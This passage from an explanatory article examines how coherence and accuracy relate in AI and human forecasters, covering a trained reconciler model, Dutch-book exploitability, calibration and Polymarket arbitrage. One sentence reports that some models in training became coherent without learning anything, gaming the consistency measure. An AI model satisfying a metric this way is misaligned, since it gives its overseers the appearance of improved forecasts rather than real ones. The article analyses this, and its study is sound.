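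The forecaster answers every question separately and explains its reasoning. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the questions, forecasts and explanations for the whole cluster. This reconciler predicts "yes" or "no" for each question, and Yuan and colleagues take the relative probability of "yes" as the new forecast.

They trained the reconciler on ForecastBench questions that had resolved before March 2026. The training penalty had three parts with about equal weight:

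- the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known;
- the size of the inconsistencies in the cluster;
- the squared distance from the original forecasts, which discourages large changes.

The test used the same 1,587 questions as the inconsistency measurements, all published after the reconciler's release. The Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375, averaged over three training runs. The table compares this with other repairs and with altered versions of the reconciler. The last two columns show the change in squared error on probabilities that should add up to 100%, and the change in violations of the rule that an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it.

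| Method | Brier score | Sums to 100% | Broader and narrower events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Reconciler without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Reconciler without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
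| Reconciler given ten runs of one question, no related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as the reconciler | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

Projection removed every inconsistency but gave less than a third of the reconciler's gain in accuracy. The theorem didn't guarantee even that gain, because the Brier score covers only the original question in each cluster. The forecaster was also less accurate on some of the added questions. Its Brier score on the opposite events was 0.176, even though a forecast for an event and one for its opposite should be equally accurate. Projection therefore often combined a better forecast with a worse one. The reconciler lowered the score on the opposite events to 0.141, nearly as low as on the original questions.

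The explanations mattered most for accuracy. Without them, the reconciler removed almost as much inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, about as much as projection. Yuan and colleagues reason that two conflicting forecasts are often based on different evidence. One might be based on a candidate's support within the party and the other on the latest polls. A model that reads both explanations can judge how far to move each forecast.

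The results give much less support to the idea that consistency itself made the forecasts more accurate. Removing the inconsistency penalty left the Brier score slightly better, and replacing the related questions with ten runs of the same question left it only slightly worse. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.70 and 0.78). Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from training a second model on past outcomes to review the forecaster's reasoning. The penalty and the related questions mainly made the forecasts consistent with each other, which is useful to someone who has to act on several of them together.

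The reconciler's advantage over a plain average of ten runs wasn't significant either (p = 0.21). Averaging needs no training and no related questions, so it is a reasonable choice for a user who wants one accurate forecast. But it leaves much of the inconsistency.

The two tests with untrained GPT-5.1 show that consistency and accuracy don't always improve together. Given the forecasts and a list of rules to satisfy, but not the explanations, the model satisfied every rule but made the forecasts less accurate. In the other test, it had the explanations but no list of rules, and it improved accuracy while leaving most of the inconsistencies in place. Kotawala found that telling the specialists their questions belonged to one set, giving them search results, or asking another model to combine their answers either failed to help or made things worse.

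### Repairs based on plausibility

FutureSearch had better results with the reviewing model it used to measure inconsistency. Projection would not change the 8% forecast for a Russian invasion of another European country or the 7% forecast for Austria, because they are coherent. A sensible repair would raise the first a little and lower the second a lot. The model reviewed the questions in date order, so it could use only earlier questions to revise a forecast.

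Brier scores improved for all nine forecasting agents, four of them significantly. The gains ranged from 0.0003 for the agent based on Claude Opus 5 to 0.0031 for the one based on Claude Sonnet 5. Second and fourth place on FutureSearch's leaderboard are about 0.003 apart. In general, the more the reviewer changed an agent's forecasts, the more that agent's score improved, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

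FutureSearch takes this as evidence that fixing an inconsistent view of the world improves forecasts. But the reviewer also gives the agents a second opinion based on its own knowledge, and the gains could come from that. Much of the reconciler's gain similarly came from reading the explanations. A fairer test would compare these results with those from the same reviewer revising each forecast without seeing the related ones.

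## Why a forecaster can be safe from Dutch books and still be wrong

Projection moves a forecaster's answers to the nearest coherent set, but the truth may lie a long way beyond it. The same geometry gives the exact relation between exploitability and error. Exploitability is the largest gap between a stated probability and its counterpart in the nearest coherent set. The true probabilities are themselves a coherent set, and the nearest coherent set can't be further away than they are. Therefore

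exploitability ≤ the largest gap between a stated probability and the true one.

If a bettor can guarantee a profit of 5 cents per dollar staked, at least one stated probability is wrong by at least five percentage points. This holds even if nobody knows the true probabilities or which stated probability is wrong.

If bettors can't make a guaranteed profit from a forecaster, that doesn't limit how wrong its forecasts can be. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent whatever questions a researcher asks, but its forecasts are useless. In general, the largest error is at most the exploitability plus the distance from the nearest coherent set of forecasts to the truth. A bettor who knows only the forecaster's prices and the logic of the questions can measure the exploitability but not that distance.

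The inequality also holds if we replace the true probabilities with those of any coherent forecaster, so it applies even if a one-off event such as an election has no true probability. A forecaster with an exploitability of 0.05 must differ from every coherent forecaster, including the best informed, by at least five percentage points on some question.

### A bettor with logic and a bettor with information

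Suppose three candidates have true chances of 70%, 20% and 10%. One forecaster is coherent but swaps the probabilities of the favourite and the outsider. Another overrates every candidate by two percentage points. The table shows the most a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked, the most a bettor who knows the true chances can expect to make, and the expected Brier score.

| Forecaster | A | B | C | Guaranteed profit | Informed bettor's expected profit | Expected Brier score |
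|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.393 |
| Incoherent | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.154 |

The incoherent forecaster's prices add up to $1.06. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each candidate takes in 35.3 cents and pays out 33.3, so she makes two cents whoever wins. Knowing the true chances wouldn't help her, because no price is off by more than two cents. This forecaster's Brier score is almost as good as the 0.153 expected for someone who states the true chances.

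Nobody can guarantee a profit against the coherent forecaster, but a bettor who knows the true chances can buy tickets on A for 10 cents that are worth 70 cents on average. She still risks losing her 10 cents, because A loses 30% of the time. Someone who ranked the two forecasters by exploitability would choose the coherent one, even though its favourite wins only 10% of the time.

A bettor may know something about the true chances without knowing them exactly. Suppose she knows only that A is at least as likely to win as C. Against the coherent forecaster, she buys half a ticket on A for 5 cents and sells half a ticket on C for 35. Her expected profit is 30 cents plus half the difference between A's true chance and C's, so it is at least 30 cents. In the game behind the exploitability formula, the bettor's opponent could choose any probability distribution over the outcomes. The bettor's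 knowledge rules out some of those distributions, and her guaranteed expected profit becomes the distance from the forecast to the nearest one left. FutureSearch's reviewing model, which flagged the forecasts about Russia and Austria, resembles such a bettor.

### What outcomes add

A bettor can also show that a coherent forecaster is wrong by betting repeatedly and waiting for the results. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) makes this a general statistical test. The bettor starts with a dollar and buys tickets at the forecaster's prices before the outcome is known, never risking more than she has. Her betting score is the factor by which she multiplies her money. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive.

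If the forecaster's probabilities are right, every bet is fair, and the bettor's expected wealth stays at one dollar. Her chance of ever reaching $1,000 is then at most one in a thousand, since a higher chance would push her expected wealth above a dollar. Statisticians call a score an "e-value" for a hypothesis if it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. A betting score is an e-value for the hypothesis that the forecaster is right.

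The bettor can choose her bets as she goes. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides on a whim each day whether to forecast rain or the temperature. The bettor needs no plan for the whole year, because she can carry her winnings from one bet to the next, multiplying together the factors by which each bet changes her money. If she has turned $1 into $1,000 after a year or two, she has convincing evidence against the forecaster.

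A bettor does best in the long run by dividing her money among the outcomes in proportion to her own probabilities. Each election then multiplies her money by her probability for the actual outcome divided by the forecaster's, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. Against the coherent forecaster in the table, a bettor who knows the true chances multiplies her money by 7 if A wins, keeps it unchanged if B wins and is left with a seventh if C wins. Over many such elections, her money typically grows by a factor of about 3.2 per election, so six are usually enough to turn $1 into $1,000. Against a coherent forecaster who says 68%, 21% and 11%, she would need about 6,900 elections.

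Comparing forecasts with outcomes therefore reveals large errors quickly but takes longer to reveal small ones. A Dutch book reveals even a tiny error immediately, but only if the error makes the forecasts contradict each other.

A low betting score is weak evidence that the forecaster is right, because the bettor's own probabilities may have been worse. A high score can also mislead if the bettor reports it selectively. If she puts a dollar on each of 20 strategies, loses 19 of them and gets $20 back from the last, she only breaks even, but reporting the last bet alone would show a 20-fold return. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, complains that countless betting scores are mathematically possible, and asks for a reason to prefer one based on the goals of the study. An obvious candidate for comparing two forecasters is the score each earns by betting against the other's prices.

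### How to pass a calibration test without knowing anything

A calibrated forecaster can know very little, so counting how often forecasts come true is a limited test, even if it seems simpler than betting. If it rains every second day, someone who always gives rain a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated.

Andrews notes that a model can be calibrated on many events but incoherent, or coherent but poorly calibrated. For example, a forecaster might cover 200 two-candidate elections. In 100 of them it gives both candidates 60%. In the other 100 it gives one candidate 60% and the other 20%, and the first candidate wins 80 times. The forecaster is calibrated, because 60% of the candidates it gave 60% win and 20% of those it gave 20% win, but it is incoherent because its probabilities for each election add up to 120% or 80%.

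| Forecast | Times given | Times right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The calibration is perfect, yet a bettor could have guaranteed herself a 20-cent profit on a pair of tickets in each of the 200 elections.

A forecaster can even achieve calibration by a method that uses no knowledge of the subject. A forecaster who does not randomise cannot do this if an opponent controls the outcomes. *U-Calibration* (2023) points out that the opponent can prevent the event whenever the forecast is at least 50% and make it happen whenever the forecast is lower. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, a result summarised in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008). This holds even if the opponent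 knows the forecaster's method, as long as the opponent must fix each outcome without seeing the random choice.

In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and records how often events happen after each forecast. Events forecast at 0% can only happen too often, and events forecast at 100% can only happen too rarely. If some forecast has a perfect record, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, the record must switch from "too often" to "too rarely" between two neighbouring forecasts, say 60% and 70%. The forecaster picks one of the two at random. If the event happens, a forecast of 60% makes the record worse and a forecast of 70% makes it better. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The forecaster weights its random choice so that the expected harm and benefit to the record nearly cancel in both cases. The gap between forecasts and frequencies therefore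 stays small in the long run, and finer steps make it smaller.

This forecaster needs only its own past record, so it doesn't have to read the question. Testers can respond by checking calibration on selected parts of the sequence, which the stronger theorem about logical inductors also covers. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes a random process that very probably produces a sequence on which such a check succeeds, because every randomised forecasting program in a broad class is miscalibrated on the same part of it.

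*Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* (Vovk, 2005) connects calibration with betting by adding a player called Skeptic, who gambles at the forecaster's odds. Vovk's forecasting algorithm needs neither randomness nor any assumption about how the outcomes arise, and it has explicit limits on its errors. The opponent in *U-Calibration* does not defeat this algorithm because Vovk uses a smoother test, which treats forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% as nearly the same. Logical induction similarly requires traders to respond continuously to prices.

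A calibrated forecaster can still lose money to a bettor who knows more. If it rains every second day and the forecaster always says 50%, a bettor who notices the pattern can double her money daily, turning $1 into $1,024 in ten days. The Brier score also separates the two, giving the forecaster 0.25 and someone who knows the pattern zero.

### Why coherence and accuracy still go together

Among the language models that Paleka and colleagues and Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. A little algebra shows where such a link can come from. Let q be an event's true probability, and write the forecaster's answers as

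q + u + v for the event, and

(1 − q) + u − v for its negation.

Here u is the amount by which both answers are too high, and v is the amount of probability the forecaster wrongly shifts from the negation to the event. The exploitability is |u|, because a bettor who uses only logic can profit from u but not from v. The total squared error is 2u² + 2v², which depends on both.

If the errors in the two answers are independent and equally large on average, then u² and v² are also equal on average, so half of the squared error can be measured without knowing any outcomes. Noise makes a forecaster both more exploitable and less accurate, so the two will be correlated when noisy forecasters are compared with steady ones. Carelessness has the same effect, because someone who overlooks the word "not" gives an answer that is wrong and also contradicts their other answer. Knowledge reduces both problems,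 because a forecaster who is sure of the right answer will give it however the question is worded.

The link should weaken when forecasters differ mainly in v. If two forecasters are equally careful but one stopped reading the news six months ago, that one will be less accurate without contradicting itself more often. Paleka and colleagues similarly point out that a stronger model can have a worse Brier score if its training data end earlier. The link should also fail when forecasters can become coherent without learning anything, as Dragonevskiy's collapsed models did in training.

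### What consistency reveals about people

Psychologists have also looked for a link between coherence and accuracy in people. Studies by Wright and colleagues between 1987 and 1994 found no consistent correlation. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to small samples and a measure of incoherence that let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Later studies did find correlations, and superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters.

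More practically, researchers can test whether the average of many people's forecasts improves when people whose answers fit together get more weight. One formula sets a person's weight at e^(−β × d), where d is the distance from the person's answers to the nearest coherent set and β controls how much incoherence reduces the weight. With β = 10, someone with a distance of 0.1 gets about 37% of the weight of someone who is fully coherent. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, applied credibility weights to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than those made coherent by the same method without weights.

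Karvetski and colleagues (2013) developed the approach further in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. In their experiments, 58 psychology students judged the probabilities of related statements on 60 topics, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data using simulated groups of up to 100 people. They first projected everybody's answers onto the nearest coherent set, then found that weighting by coherence cut the average error by up to 21.4% compared with a plain average. The gain therefore came from the weighting, not the projection.

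The weights worked better when students went through all the other topics between statements on the same topic. Someone who sees the Armstrong and Aldrin questions together can make the numbers add up without knowing the answer. When the questions are far apart, a student who is guessing will probably forget the earlier numbers, but one who knows the answer will repeat it. By the same reasoning, a language model's coherence should be better evidence of its knowledge when we ask each question in a separate session than when we put them all in one prompt.

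Coherence on a student's other 59 topics was a much poorer guide, helping only slightly when the related questions were far apart and hardly at all when they were together. In this task, coherence was mainly a sign that a student knew a particular answer, rather than a sign of good judgment in general.

Collins and colleagues found a different pattern in experiments where 2,858 people estimated the proportions of two turtle species on an imaginary island. Participants received enough statistics to calculate the right answers with Bayes' theorem, so accuracy depended on reasoning coherently. Weighting estimates by coherence cut the error by up to 38.0%, and coherence on one set of estimates helped to predict accuracy on another, because both needed the same skill. Forecasting real events takes both knowledge of the subject and the ability to combine probabilities.

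Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which made them coherent by accident. With the heaviest weighting for coherence, larger groups did slightly worse than medium-sized ones, because they were more likely to include one of these four and give that person most of the weight. Karvetski and colleagues had found the same problem with negations, and their results improved when they left out the rule that a statement and its negation must add up to 100%, since students who had no idea could satisfy it by answering 50% to both. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon, and that Armstrong wasn't, is also coherent, so weighting by coherence can't distinguish this student from an expert.

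### Prices that contradict each other

Conversely, prices on prediction markets can be useful as forecasts but inconsistent with one another. On Polymarket, the best-known example, people trade "yes" and "no" tickets that pay a dollar if that answer turns out to be correct. Economists commonly read the prices as probabilities, and traders lose money if they misjudge events.

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) looked for Dutch books, which traders call arbitrage, against the prices in Polymarket markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They found at least one in 7,051 of 17,218 yes-or-no questions, and in 662 of 1,578 markets with several possible outcomes. They estimate that traders made about $40 million from them, including $2 million made by a single account.

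These figures probably overstate true Dutch books. Saguillo and colleagues worked from completed trades and carried a ticket's last price forward for up to two and a half hours, so some of the prices they compared may never have been available at the same moment. They also let traders leave out unlikely outcomes, and a bettor who does that can lose. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) counted only trades that locked in a profit through a complete set of tickets or through Polymarket's system for exchanging them, and found $291,424 for the same year. They attribute the difference to measuring different things. But they also followed the live market for a week in May 2026 and found that "yes" and "no" prices for the same question mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 glitches in the data feed. Most of the apparent contradictions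 within single yes-or-no questions may therefore come from comparing prices at different times.

Contradictions between separate markets are harder to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election. An automatic check reduced its suggestions to 374 pairs, and a manual check confirmed only 13. Traders had made about $95,000 from those 13 pairs.

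Some contradictions persist because exploiting them ties up money. Suppose the "yes" tickets on every candidate in an election cost 98 cents in total. A trader who buys them all is certain to gain 2 cents, but if the election is a year away, her return is about 2%, and a savings account might earn her more. Polymarket lets traders exchange certain sets of "no" tickets for cash and "yes" tickets before the result, but offers no exchange in the other direction. In sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026, Gebele and colleagues recorded 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the direction without an exchange and 36 in the direction with one. The tickets may therefore total 98 cents because traders must wait for their money, even if every trader's beliefs are coherent.

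The accuracy of the prices is a separate matter. Saguillo and colleagues write that prediction markets forecast the 2024 election better than traditional media tools, but they cite an article from 2022. Still, small contradictions are no reason to dismiss the prices. If the tickets on ten candidates add up to $1.03 instead of $1, the contradiction alone shows only that at least one price is wrong by at least 0.3 cents.

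When the ticket prices for all the candidates add up to more than a dollar, traders can profit by selling a ticket on every candidate, which pushes the sum back towards a dollar. They would make the same trades whether the favourite's ticket should be priced at 70 cents or 10. Correcting that price from 10 cents to 70 requires traders who know something about the election.
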